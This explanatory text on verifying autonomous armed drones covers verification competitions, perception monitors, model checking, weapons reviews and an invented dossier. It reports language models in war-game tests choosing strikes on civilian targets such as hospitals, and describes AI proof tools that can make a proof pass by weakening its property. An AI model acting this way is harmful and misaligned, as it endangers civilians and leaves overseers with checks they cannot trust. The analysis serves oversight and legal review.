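An annual competition shows how far these tools have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of test problems, including these:

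| Network | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|
| Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, about 60 per cent accurate | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| A cut-down version of the YOLO object detector, for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the same object after a small change to the image |
| Classifiers for an indoor robot's camera, with up to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees |
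| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 of its input values change slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,082. These are substantial results, and the last row shows that tools can at least attempt large networks. But the permitted changes are tiny, and a drone's camera moves by far more than a hundredth of a millimetre between frames.

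Under the strict scoring rule, three of the seven tools also gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling. Under a rule that allowed for tiny rounding differences, the total rose to 495, across five tools. The winner had none under either rule. The organisers had found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. An assessor should therefore ask for a check with a second tool and for tests on the weapon's own processor.

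α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when thirteen tools took part. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tightened the rules, so that a counterexample that depends on a rounding tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof. They concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network, and they still call neural-network verification an open problem.

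Exact analysis can become impractical for large networks, because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons that may switch on or off within the permitted changes. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) therefore offers a second mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. The tool can also check whether small changes to a network's weights affect its answers. This matters for drones because engineers often store weights with fewer digits to fit a network onto a small processor. With changes of up to 0.2 per cent in one layer, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage, the tool proved that a classifier of handwritten digits kept the right label for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The other 31 may also be safe, but the tool could not prove it.

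None of this would have protected the clinic. If the classifier labels an image of the clinic "warehouse" and no small change to the image alters that label, the label is robust even though it is wrong. Robustness proofs start from images whose correct labels are already known, and they cover only small changes to those images. A photograph of the same clinic at dusk may differ too much from them for the proofs to apply.

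To prove more, engineers need a mathematical link between the world and the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a paper on autonomous landing, supplies one for runways. It uses camera geometry to calculate what the network receives from each aircraft position, then divides the landing problem into robustness checks that existing tools can run. One of the 2025 competition problems, on aircraft taxiing, replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images from the aircraft's position and heading. The proofs then cover only the images that the generator can produce. Geometry can predict much of a runway's appearance because a runway has straight edges in known places, but there is no comparable formula for the appearance of every clinic.

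### Contracts for perception

Engineers can also work in the other direction and specify what the perception system must deliver. A perception contract is a simple description that covers every report the real system might give under stated conditions. An example is "the reported position is always within 20 metres of the true one". A proof about the vehicle that relies only on the contract holds for any camera and network that meet it.

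*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built such contracts from data for lane-keeping cars and landing aircraft, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. But the real perception system is too complicated for anyone to prove that it meets the contract, so researchers test whether it does on a sample of recorded inputs and outputs. The proof is only as strong as that sample, so the 30,000 trials are still necessary.

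The same paper proposes that a vehicle estimate its own uncertainty while it operates and act on the most dangerous possibility. This works well for distances. If a hospital may be anywhere from 650 to 750 metres away, the drone assumes 650 and holds fire, because that is less than the 710 metres worked out earlier for the 500-metre rule. The method works less well for categories, because almost any building could be a clinic. A drone that always acted on the worst possibility would never attack any building, so somebody has to decide how small a probability it should ignore.

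*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the contract from the rest of the system. The paper again uses TaxiNet, but assumes the network could output anything, then works out which outputs must be ruled out to keep the vehicle safe.

The code published by Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrates such a condition. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and points further left. It stays on the taxiway only if the controller turns it right, so the contract must exclude any pair of reports that would send the aircraft straight or left. One such pair is "on the centre-line" and "pointing straight". If errors in position and heading are independent, the measured error rates imply that TaxiNet would give that pair about 1.6 per cent of the time in this state. Confusing "left" with "far left" has no effect, because the controller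 treats them alike. A contract derived this way is useful to a buyer because it separates errors that endanger the aircraft from those that only lower the accuracy score.

### Monitors that reject doubtful images

A contract holds only under its stated conditions, so the vehicle needs a way to detect when those conditions no longer hold. A classifier can become much less accurate in unfamiliar surroundings. In another of the 2025 competition problems, a network that recognised 96 per cent of German traffic signs recognised only 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even after its designers had removed the signs with no German equivalent. Protective markings, vehicles and buildings also vary between countries.

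Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time monitor to the taxiing system. They had found patterns of activity inside TaxiNet that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards it and takes another, and after several rejections in a row it stops. The published counts for heading show what the monitor achieved:

| | Heading correct | Heading wrong | Total |
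|---|---|---|---|
| Images the monitor accepted | 6,935 | 2,190 | 9,125 |
| Images the monitor rejected | 840 | 1,143 | 1,983 |

The monitor rejected about a third of the wrong headings, along with 840 correct ones. These rejections made the simulated aircraft safer. In the hand calculation, excluding runs in which the system stops, the chance of exceeding the heading limit by the end of the second step falls from about 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But nearly a quarter of the accepted images had the wrong heading, so acceptance by a monitor is weak evidence that a report is true.

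One military proposal relies on the classifier's own confidence to flag possible mistakes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes software that helps a submarine's crew classify ships. In its example, a harpoon on a fishing boat's deck pushes the classifier towards "military". Neither label reaches a high enough confidence, so the software prompts the crew for help and highlights the harpoon as the cause, so they can recognise the mistake. If the harpoon had pushed confidence in "military" above the threshold, the software would not have alerted the crew.

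AJPF can check that the decision layer obeys a monitor:

□ (A fire(t) → B familiar(t))

The positive wording matters here too, because a monitor that has crashed raises no alarms. But even a monitor that detects every unfamiliar image would accept an image of the clinic in the former warehouse, because the building looks like thousands of other warehouses from the air.

### Categories that a sensor cannot settle

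The clinic has a definite use that someone on the ground could confirm. Some of the most important categories in international humanitarian law are even harder to handle, because engineers cannot write down what a correct report would be.

Testers can check a program's belief that a target is inside the boundary on the map. The boundary is a list of coordinates and the target has a position, so geometry gives the right answer. Testers can measure errors in metres, and they can place markers at surveyed points and count the program's mistakes. The map itself may be wrong or out of date, but staff can check it separately.

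Suppose two people are digging beside a road at night. If they are burying a bomb for one side in the conflict, they are taking a direct part in hostilities, but if they are repairing a water pipe for the village, they are civilians whom nobody may attack. The two scenes can produce identical images. A classifier assigns the same label to identical images, so it must then be wrong about one of the scenes, however good the camera is. Longer observation may supply more evidence, but the people's legal status still depends on what they are doing and for whom, which a camera does not record directly.

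| Category | What decides it | Can engineers specify a correct report? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a mapped boundary | Coordinates | Yes, with an error in metres |
| Carries a visible red cross of a stated size | Shape and colour | Largely, for stated light and distance |
| Clinic | The building's use | Only in part, since a clinic may have no marking |
| Civilian | Whether the person belongs to an armed force or group, which clothing may not reveal | No |
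| Surrendering | Whether the person is expressing an intention to give up the fight | No, only for some common signs |
| Taking a direct part in hostilities | What the person is doing, its likely effect and its connection to the conflict | No |

Engineers can replace a difficult category like "surrendering" with visible signs that a classifier can learn, such as raised hands or a white flag. But a wounded soldier may be unable to raise both hands, and someone waving for help may look from the air like someone surrendering. A proof or test would apply to the signs rather than to surrender, and somebody with legal authority would have to decide whether the signs are a good enough substitute.

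Measurement has the same difficulty, because testers can count a classifier's errors only if they know the right answers. If two legal advisers disagree about 3 per cent of the test images, nobody can show that the classifier is wrong in fewer than 1 case in 10,000. The four responses therefore have no reliable basis for categories like "civilian". PRISM needs an error rate, robustness proofs need correctly labelled images, and a contract needs a definition. A monitor can still flag an unfamiliar image, but these mistakes often occur in ordinary-looking scenes.

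### What the proof leaves for testers

Researchers who verify decision layers acknowledge these problems, but argue that separating decisions from perception shows exactly what remains to be tested. A single network that turned camera images directly into commands to fire would have the same recognition problems, and nobody could check its decisions. Luckcuck also recommends designing the rest of the system so that failures in learned components do not spread.

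For the invented ROE card, the proof shows that the program fires only if it holds three beliefs, so testers can focus on how each belief could be false.

| Belief required before firing | Error that could cause a forbidden attack | Error that only prevents an attack | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a military objective | Reporting a civilian object as military | Missing a military objective | Flights over objects whose use is known |
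| Authorised | Keeping an authorisation after its withdrawal | Losing a valid authorisation | Delaying and jamming messages |
| Clear of listed sites | Placing a listed site too far away | Placing it too close | Surveyed points with known coordinates |

The proof also reduces the testing needed. If each of the three beliefs can go wrong in ten ways, an unverified system has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations to test. Once a proof covers the program's response to every combination of beliefs, testers can examine the 30 faults one belief at a time. They still have to look for causes that affect several beliefs at once, such as jamming, which can block a withdrawal of authorisation and corrupt the drone's position.

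Directed testing can improve perception, as another civil study of a Boeing taxiing system showed. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a special programming language to describe families of runway scenes, then ran the scenes in a flight simulator to look for failures. They sorted the failures by cause, confirmed the causes with further tests, and retrained the network. Retraining eliminated several kinds of failure and improved the system overall, but this kind of search cannot show that no failures remain.

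The reply is convincing where testers can establish the truth, as they can for positions, messages and marked buildings. It is much weaker for "identified as a military objective" when that depends on who a person is or what they are doing. Testers know from the proof that they should check this belief, but they have no agreed answers to check it against. If the ROE depend on such a belief, it is safer for the program to accept it only from a named person who has seen the evidence. That person can also be wrong, especially if the evidence is the same label that the classifier gave the clinic.

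## Changes that invalidate a proof

A model-checking proof holds for one version of a program, one list of properties and one set of assumptions, including those in the environment model. Weapons in service change often. Commanders issue new ROE when a unit moves to another theatre, engineers update the software and retrain the classifier, and a drone may receive a new camera or missile. After each change, engineers have to work out how much of the proof still holds.

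### What to check again

| Change | What still holds | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New ROE | The old proofs, but only for the old rules | The translation of every new or altered rule, and the program against it |
| Update to the decision program | Nothing, unless engineers can show that the update cannot affect a property | Every other property |
| Retrained classifier | Proofs about how the program responds to its beliefs | Error rates, robustness proofs and the perception contract; whether the labels still match the program's |
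| New sensor | The same proofs, if the sensor sends only messages that the environment model already contains | Range, accuracy and the physical model |
| New weapon | Proofs about authorisation and identification | Safe distances, timing and expected civilian harm |
| Learning in the field | Depends on what the vehicle changes | The changed part and everything that relies on it, before the vehicle acts on the change |

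New ROE can undermine a proof without any change to the program. Suppose the commander raises the minimum distance from hospitals from 500 to 800 metres. The property □ (A fire(t) → B clear(t)) contains no distance, so its proof still holds, but "clear" must now reflect the new minimum. With the same truck, missile and measurement errors as in the earlier example, the drone must measure at least 800 + 180 + 20 + 10 = 1,010 metres instead of 710. If nobody changes that threshold, the drone passes every AJPF check but breaks the new order.

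A new weapon has a similar effect. If the replacement missile flies for 20 seconds instead of 10, the truck can move 22 × 15 = 330 metres after the program's last check, and the safe distance under the original 500-metre rule rises to 860 metres.

A new prohibition adds a property that the program must be proved to satisfy. If the existing program satisfies it, the earlier proofs remain valid. But the program may well violate it, because nobody wrote the program with that rule in mind. Engineers then have to edit the program, and any of the earlier proofs might no longer hold for the edited version.

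The repair of the fuel bug in the simulated civil aircraft shows how a small edit could invalidate earlier proofs. The fix was a single instruction that deletes a fuel reading. Three other properties require the program to hold a fuel reading when it orders the aircraft to taxi, cruise or approach. If the engineers had placed the deletion slightly too early, the program would have satisfied the property that prompted the repair but violated one of those three. Webster and colleagues print a second run for the fuel property, but an assessor would want to see the others rerun too. An assessor would also want reruns after an update to the interpreter that runs the agent, since a new version could choose between plans differently.

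Engineers can avoid some rechecks by treating rules as data. Suppose a drone reads a mission file to learn whether zone 4 is open for attacks, and AJPF has checked both cases. A commander can then open or close the zone without a new proof, although someone still has to check the file. The aircraft study took a similar approach to sensor range. Its physical model covered ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, so the result would still apply to an otherwise identical sensor with a range of 18,000 feet, but not 15,000 feet.

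### How long a recheck takes

The second run for the fuel property took almost two hours. At that rate, one computer checking 20 properties one after another would take about 40 hours. Each repair after a failed check can require rechecking every property, so three repairs might mean four full rounds, or about 160 hours. This estimate is rough because some properties can take much longer to check than others.

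Running the checks in parallel would avoid most of that waiting. The run used at most 70 megabytes of memory, so 20 copies would need about 1.4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. With enough processor cores, on one machine or several, the whole set would take about as long as its slowest check. The run dates from September 2012, so newer processors would shorten that time too.

Faster computers help less as the program grows. When Dennis and colleagues checked a satellite and allowed one thruster to fail, the run took more than 7 minutes instead of 10 seconds, about 44 times as long, although it also tested a stronger property. Adding one kind of message could therefore cancel the gains from many years of better hardware.

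Modular proofs limit how much a change can invalidate, and they let Kamali and colleagues keep their earlier results about convoys of cars. That limit holds only if the contract between the components is complete. If the old route planner always replied within a second and the agent relied on this, but the contract didn't mention it, a slower planner could satisfy the contract and still cause a failure.

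Computing time also excludes the time lawyers need to approve the translation of a new rule and the time engineers need to update the environment model and trace the cause of each failed check. A unit that receives new ROE on Monday and flies on Tuesday could have its verification results in time but still be without a reviewed translation of the rules.

### Agents that change themselves

Engineers can recheck an update before they release it, but a vehicle that alters its own plans during a mission would have to check them on board, perhaps within seconds. Gordon worked on this problem at the US Naval Research Laboratory in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011). Each agent's plan is a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows that the agent may follow only under certain conditions. The agent learns by changing the arrows and their conditions. Designers verify the plan before the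 mission, and the agent verifies it again after every change. If the new plan violates a property, the agent uses the counterexample to choose a different change or a repair.

Gordon speeds up rechecking in two ways. First, some kinds of change provably preserve some kinds of property, so the agent can skip the check. For example, deleting an arrow only removes possible runs, so if no run contained an unauthorised shot before, none does afterwards. Adding an arrow gives no such assurance, and even a deletion can leave the agent stuck in one state, so that it never turns back after a recall. Second, for changes without a guarantee, Gordon's algorithms recheck only the affected part of the plan. In experiments, one of them ran up to half a billion times faster than a full check.

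These guarantees do not carry over directly to BDI programs. Suppose a drone tries its plans in order of priority, with "ask the commander to confirm" above "attack". Deleting the first plan adds behaviour, because "attack" can then run in situations where it never ran before.

Re-verifying a group of agents is harder still. Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander with two, two and three states, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of states. When one rover learns, an agent has to rebuild the joint plan and check it again, because the rover could follow all its own rules and still break one that applies to the group. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, which would be a serious obstacle for a large swarm.

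*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) outlines a similar scheme for Gwendolen agents. The agent keeps a "self-model", a list of its actions with the conditions each one needs and the results it should produce. By comparing expected with actual results, it can notice when an action keeps failing. A planner then looks for a replacement among the existing actions, or the agent learns a description of a new one, and AJPF checks the patched plans. The paper's example is a Mars rover whose usual route becomes blocked. It sets out a research programme and does not report a working system.

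They assume that a changed action normally requires new verification, but suggest that the whole system may not need re-verifying if the new action achieves some or all of what the old one did. This is much more convincing when the new action achieves all of it, since a later step in the plan may depend on the missing part. Even a complete replacement can differ in timing. If the rover finds a longer way round, the agent updates the self-model to allow more time. On the drone, a release mechanism that took 4 seconds instead of 2 would raise the safe distance from the hospital from 710 to 740 metres. AJPF does not measure time, so it would pass the patched plan.

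Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms. They warn that the approach may not suit systems that cannot safely learn from failure, such as autonomous drones, and say that a controlled stop would be safest in those cases. For an armed drone, this is a good reason to freeze the program during a mission and do any learning on the ground.

Luckcuck and colleagues expect their architecture for explainable robots to suit systems that learn new plans, as long as both the agent and the component that writes explanations can read those plans. An investigator could then find out why the robot followed a learned plan, but AJPF would not have checked that plan because AJPF runs before the robot operates.

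### Cheaper proofs

AI has sharply reduced the human effort needed to write proofs. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now do much of that kind of work.

A team with AI tools that write proofs could produce a new proof after every software update. It could also prove properties of the code around the agent, such as the program that passes the agent's orders to the motors, which many projects only test. The team would not have to trust the AI's reasoning, because a separate program checks each step of the proof.

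Verifiers don't need to ask a commander whether memory errors are allowed, but a rule about attacks near hospitals differs between missions, and its meaning depends on the people who issued it. An AI would prove that an agent follows a misprinted version of that rule as readily as the correct one, and the proof would not prevent a classifier from labelling a clinic as a warehouse.

Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to accept one that shows less than intended. When a proof fails, a tool can fix the program, but it can also make the proof succeed by weakening the property or adding an assumption. If the tool can edit all the files, a hurried engineer may see only that the proof passed. The commander's staff should therefore control the file of properties and assumptions, and the tool should be able to change only the program and the proof.

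### When a learned model decides

AJPF cannot check a language model or other trained network that chooses actions, because the network has no library of readable plans to explore. In such a system, a proof can cover only a layer of ordinary rules between the model and the weapon, much like Arkin's governor. That proof holds whatever the model proposes, so it remains valid when engineers replace the model.

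The rule layer must not get its facts from the model it restrains. If the model proposes attacking a building and also reports that the building is a barracks, one error both creates the proposal and gets it approved. That information has to come from another source, such as a named officer or a separately tested map. Even then, evidence about how the model chooses among the permitted attacks has to come from tests.

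*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, from October 2025, describes one such test. The test simulated air conflicts among six unnamed nations, with the same language model controlling all six in each conflict. Each conflict lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Three models each played ten conflicts in each of three regions, for a total of 90.

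| Model | Conflicts with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per conflict | Dual-use strikes per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. In the study, each civilian or dual-use target had a harm score based on deaths in past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score of the strikes on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision per model would not have detected this rise.

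A conflict allows at most 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets only a small fraction of the time. But the ban on attacking civilians has no permitted error rate. Half the available actions were strikes, which the study acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study also did not test human officers for comparison. The strikes on dual-use targets were not necessarily unlawful.

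A very simple rule layer would have blocked all the civilian strikes, because the list of actions named each target correctly. In the field, identifying a hospital is often the hard part. The test therefore measures what models do with true information, and a real system would add perception errors to any the model makes.

Later models did better on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Military lawyers wrote checklists for judging the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of opportunities, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. The three models small enough to run on a vehicle scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent. All three judges were also among the nine models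 tested, which weakens the design, though the checklists limited their discretion.

Models that missed the legal constraints in a scenario also tended to violate them. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. A model's refusal rate on military questions was a poor predictor of its compliance. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent, but Claude complied more often.

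In the study most relevant to re-verification, Li and colleagues measured legal compliance before and after compression, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits.

| Small model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

Compression more than halved compliance in all three models, though it involves no retraining or new instructions and a contractor might regard it as routine packaging. A test result therefore applies only to the exact version tested, and the version that will run on the vehicle has to be tested again after compression as well as after retraining.

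Another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), tested 21 models against military legal and ethical doctrine and also found large differences between them. These tests are useful for rejecting a model, but they cannot show that a model will never propose an unlawful attack, so the rule layer is still necessary even for the highest-scoring model.

### Tying the weapons review to a registered version

Because of these changes, a commander needs a way to tell whether the drone on the runway is the one that engineers checked. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposed one in November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under AULA, a defence ministry would enter each autonomous system in an independent register, along with a cryptographic record of its software and model state, and tie its weapons review to that state. If an update or learning in the field altered the system, the next scheduled verification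 would detect the mismatch, and the system would lose some or all of its authority to act.

Under the proposal, a planner would also pair paragraphs of a mission order with machine-readable clauses, and a legal officer would review them. A component called the legal interlock would test each proposed action against the clauses and allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. Some kinds of attack could require separate approvals from the interlocks of several designated officers. A chip on the vehicle would apply the clauses when communications fail, and the vehicle would have authority only within limits on area, time and target type set before launch. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, with four clauses on the chip and two on a remote server.

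The register would be useful for proofs too, if it also recorded the properties, the environment model and the version of the checker. An assessor could then see whether a proof matches a given drone. But a cryptographic record shows only that something has changed. A corrected spelling mistake would trigger the same mismatch as a missing authorisation test, so engineers would still have to decide what to recheck. The record also would not reveal changes outside the system. If an enemy repainted its vehicles, the classifier's error rate would rise but the registered state would stay the same.

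AULA is a proposal, and the paper describes its claims to prevent particular failures as "design claims". The paper calls for a formal specification, a threat model and a proof that a system can never pass on more authority than it received. Simulations comparing AI agents with and without the architecture were under way when the paper appeared, but quantitative results were not yet available. The simulations would also need to measure how much delay the interlock adds to each decision.

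A more direct test for a weapon would be to install an altered classifier on a registered drone and count the actions the drone can take before the interlock detects the change. Testers could also cut the radio link just before a commander withdraws authorisation, or give the interlock a false report about a target. The false report would probably cause a forbidden attack, because the interlock applies its clauses to the information it receives. The paper leaves the use of AULA on lethal autonomous weapons to a later publication.

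## Using a proof in a weapons review

A state has to determine in a weapons review whether a drone is lawful. Military lawyers usually conduct the review, with advice from engineers, doctors and specialists in weapon effects. Their file can include a proof about the drone's decision program, but even a current proof that matches the exact software on the drone does not make the drone lawful.

### What Article 36 requires

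Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of armed conflict, applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty covers purchases, so a state that buys a drone must reach its own conclusion even if the seller's lawyers have approved the drone. Because the duty begins with study and development, lawyers can ask for a different design before anyone has built the weapon.

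The article prescribes no procedure, so each state chooses who conducts the review and what evidence the reviewers need. The state does not have to publish the result. On the usual reading, reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use. They need not foresee every abuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, China, France and Russia. The United States, India, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye are not, but American forces have reviewed new weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol. Many argue that it does, because a state that must not use unlawful weapons has to find out whether its weapons are lawful.

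Commonly cited counts put the number of states with a regular weapons review procedure below twenty. The true number may be higher, because governments treat reviews as confidential legal advice, but most parties to the Protocol have never shown that they have a procedure.

Reviewers generally want to know four things:

- whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright, for instance because it causes unnecessary suffering;
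- whether its users can aim it at a particular lawful target;
- whether they can limit its effects as the law requires;
- under what conditions of use the answers stay favourable.

The conditions of use are especially important for an autonomous weapon, since the same drone may be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over a town. According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico told the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) that legal reviews are necessary to identify in advance the conditions that make such weapons compatible with the law. States set up the group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons.

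### What the Pentagon asks for

The United States has published the most detailed requirements for testing. Its defence department first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

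The directive calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing. Together these have to show that the weapon:

- functions as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures;
- completes an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and otherwise ends the attack or asks the operator for further instructions;
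- is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour in complicated surroundings. If engineers change the weapon after its operational tests, they have to test it again, including for new operating states and changes in how the software moves between states.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. It exempts some types, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review before the development decision and a further review before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

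The directive does not prescribe model checking, and "verification" in it includes inspections and tests. Still, some of its demands suit a model checker well. Engineers could write the requirement to end the attack or consult the operator as

□ (B limitReached → ◇ (A endAttack ∨ A askOperator))

AJPF could check this for every order of messages in the environment model, but it could not check that the response comes in time. Engineers could also use the states it explores as a starting point for comparing an updated version with the old one.

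The demand about adaptive enemies covers tricks such as putting a false radar on a school bus or learning which signals make the drone turn back. Engineers can add the tricks they think of to the environment model, but to find the others they need people who try to defeat the weapon.

### Which evidence answers which question

| Question in the review | Main evidence | What a proof can add |
|---|---|---|
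| Does any rule ban the weapon outright? | Technical description, list of the state's treaties, medical data on injuries | Nothing |
| Can its users aim it at a lawful target? | Trials of recognition and accuracy | The program attacks only what it believes to be a lawful target |
| Can they limit its effects? | Measurements of blast, fragments and miss distance | The program respects the distances and times that engineers derive from those measurements |
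| Under what conditions is its use lawful? | All of the above, plus orders, training and communications tests | The program carries out the limits that the reviewers set |

One CCW protocol bans weapons whose main effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Reviewers check for this by examining the warhead. If its casing is made of such material, even a perfect decision program would not make the weapon comply.

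A proof adds little to the question about aiming because the program can act correctly on a wrong label, as in the example of the clinic in the former warehouse. It is most useful for checking whether a weapon will stay within its conditions of use. Suppose the reviewers conclude that a drone is lawful only inside a mapped zone and only for two hours after launch. They need to know whether the drone will keep to those limits when the radio fails, the target moves or a second order arrives halfway through the first. A model checker can check all such combinations in its model.

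The reviewers have to separate limits enforced by the program from those enforced by people. "Do not use this drone in towns" may mean that the program checks the drone's position against a map of towns, or that commanders will not send it to one. A proof can cover the map check, but the reviewers should rely on orders and training, not the proof, as evidence that commanders will comply.

### A dossier for an invented aircraft

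This example uses an invented unmanned aircraft that attacks air-defence radars mounted on vehicles. Its missiles carry ordinary explosive warheads and take 10 seconds to reach the target. Reviewers have found no treaty that bans the warhead. The engineers have checked the aircraft's decision program with AJPF and submit the following dossier, in which every figure is invented.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Assumption | Evidence for the assumption | Limit on use |
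|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only with current authorisation | □ (A fire(t) → B authorised(t)) | Holds | An authorisation lapses 60 seconds after its last renewal | 500 trials with the radio jammed; it always lapsed on time | No attack if civilians could reach the target within 70 seconds |
| Fire only at targets inside the zone | □ (A fire(t) → B inZone(t)) | Holds | The measured position is within 20 metres of the true one | 300 flights over surveyed points, with no larger error | Draw the zone 30 metres inside the permitted area; no use while navigation signals are jammed |
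| Fire only at radar vehicles | □ (A fire(t) → B radar(t)) | Holds | The classifier never reports a civilian vehicle as a radar | 1,000 desert trials with civilian vehicles, with 4 errors | Desert only; an officer confirms each target from separate evidence |
| Turn back after a recall | □ (B recalled → ◇ B returning) | Fails with two targets, holds with one | The mission file lists one target | An officer checks the file before launch | One target per flight |
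| Fire only if a commander has judged the attack proportionate | □ (A fire(t) → B judged(t)) | Holds | The commander had a sound estimate of civilian harm | None | Attack only where no civilians are at risk |

The 70 seconds in the first row come from the worst case. The commander sees a bus approaching and stops renewing the authorisation, but a renewal has just reached the aircraft. The program may still fire at any time in the next 60 seconds, and the missile takes another 10 to arrive. A bus travelling at 20 metres a second covers 1,400 metres in those 70 seconds, so the commander has to know that no such vehicle is within that distance of the target by road. If nobody can watch that much road, the reviewers could require a renewal every 10 seconds, which would reduce the distance to 400 metres but make the aircraft lose its authorisation more often.

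The 30 metres in the second row allow for a position error of 20 metres and a missile miss of 10. With no failures in 300 flights, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that larger errors occur in fewer than about 1 per cent of flights like these. None of the flights took place under jamming, so the reviewers exclude jamming.

The assumption in the third row is false. The classifier made 4 errors in 1,000 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9 per cent. At that rate, if 200 civilian vehicles came into view during a campaign, the classifier would probably mislabel one or two of them as radars. The formula would still hold, because it concerns only the program's beliefs. The reviewers therefore require an officer to confirm each target using evidence other than the classifier's label, such as intercepted radar signals.

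The failed check in the fourth row produced a counterexample in which a recall arrives while the aircraft is switching to its second target, and the plan for the new target replaces the plan for returning. The engineers have not yet fixed this, but the check passed when they reran it with a single target. The reviewers can allow single-target flights in the meantime. A dossier should include such failures because they explain limits that would otherwise look arbitrary to the unit following them.

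The empty cell in the last row also leads to a limit. A commander can't judge proportionality well from a poor estimate of civilian harm, and nobody has tested the estimates. Until somebody does, the reviewers allow only attacks in which no civilians are at risk. Because of the first row, the area has to stay clear of civilians for the full 70 seconds, not only when the commander looks.

Together, the entries in the last column form a draft of the conditions for approval: desert, unjammed navigation, one target per flight, an officer's confirmation, no civilians at risk and none able to arrive within 70 seconds. The reviewers may decide that an aircraft with so many restrictions is not worth buying. They may also find that the limits depend on one another. If an enemy who jams the radio usually jams navigation too, the aircraft can rarely fly in the conditions for which the engineers designed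 the 60-second timer.

### Questions for the engineers

A lawyer does not need to read temporal logic to examine such a dossier. The following questions should bring out most of its weaknesses.

- **Which order or legal rule does each formula translate, and what did the translation leave out?** The answer should name the lawyer who approved it. For the invented aircraft, "current" authorisation became a 60-second timer, and a commander should have made that choice.
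- **Did you check the program that will fly, or a description of it?** If it was a description, the engineers need evidence that the two behave alike.
- **What can never happen in your environment model?** A good answer is a list, with a reason for each exclusion. "Two recalls in a row" might be on it because nobody thought of them.
- **Can you show me a run in which the aircraft fires?** If they cannot, the prohibitions may hold only because the program never attacks anything.
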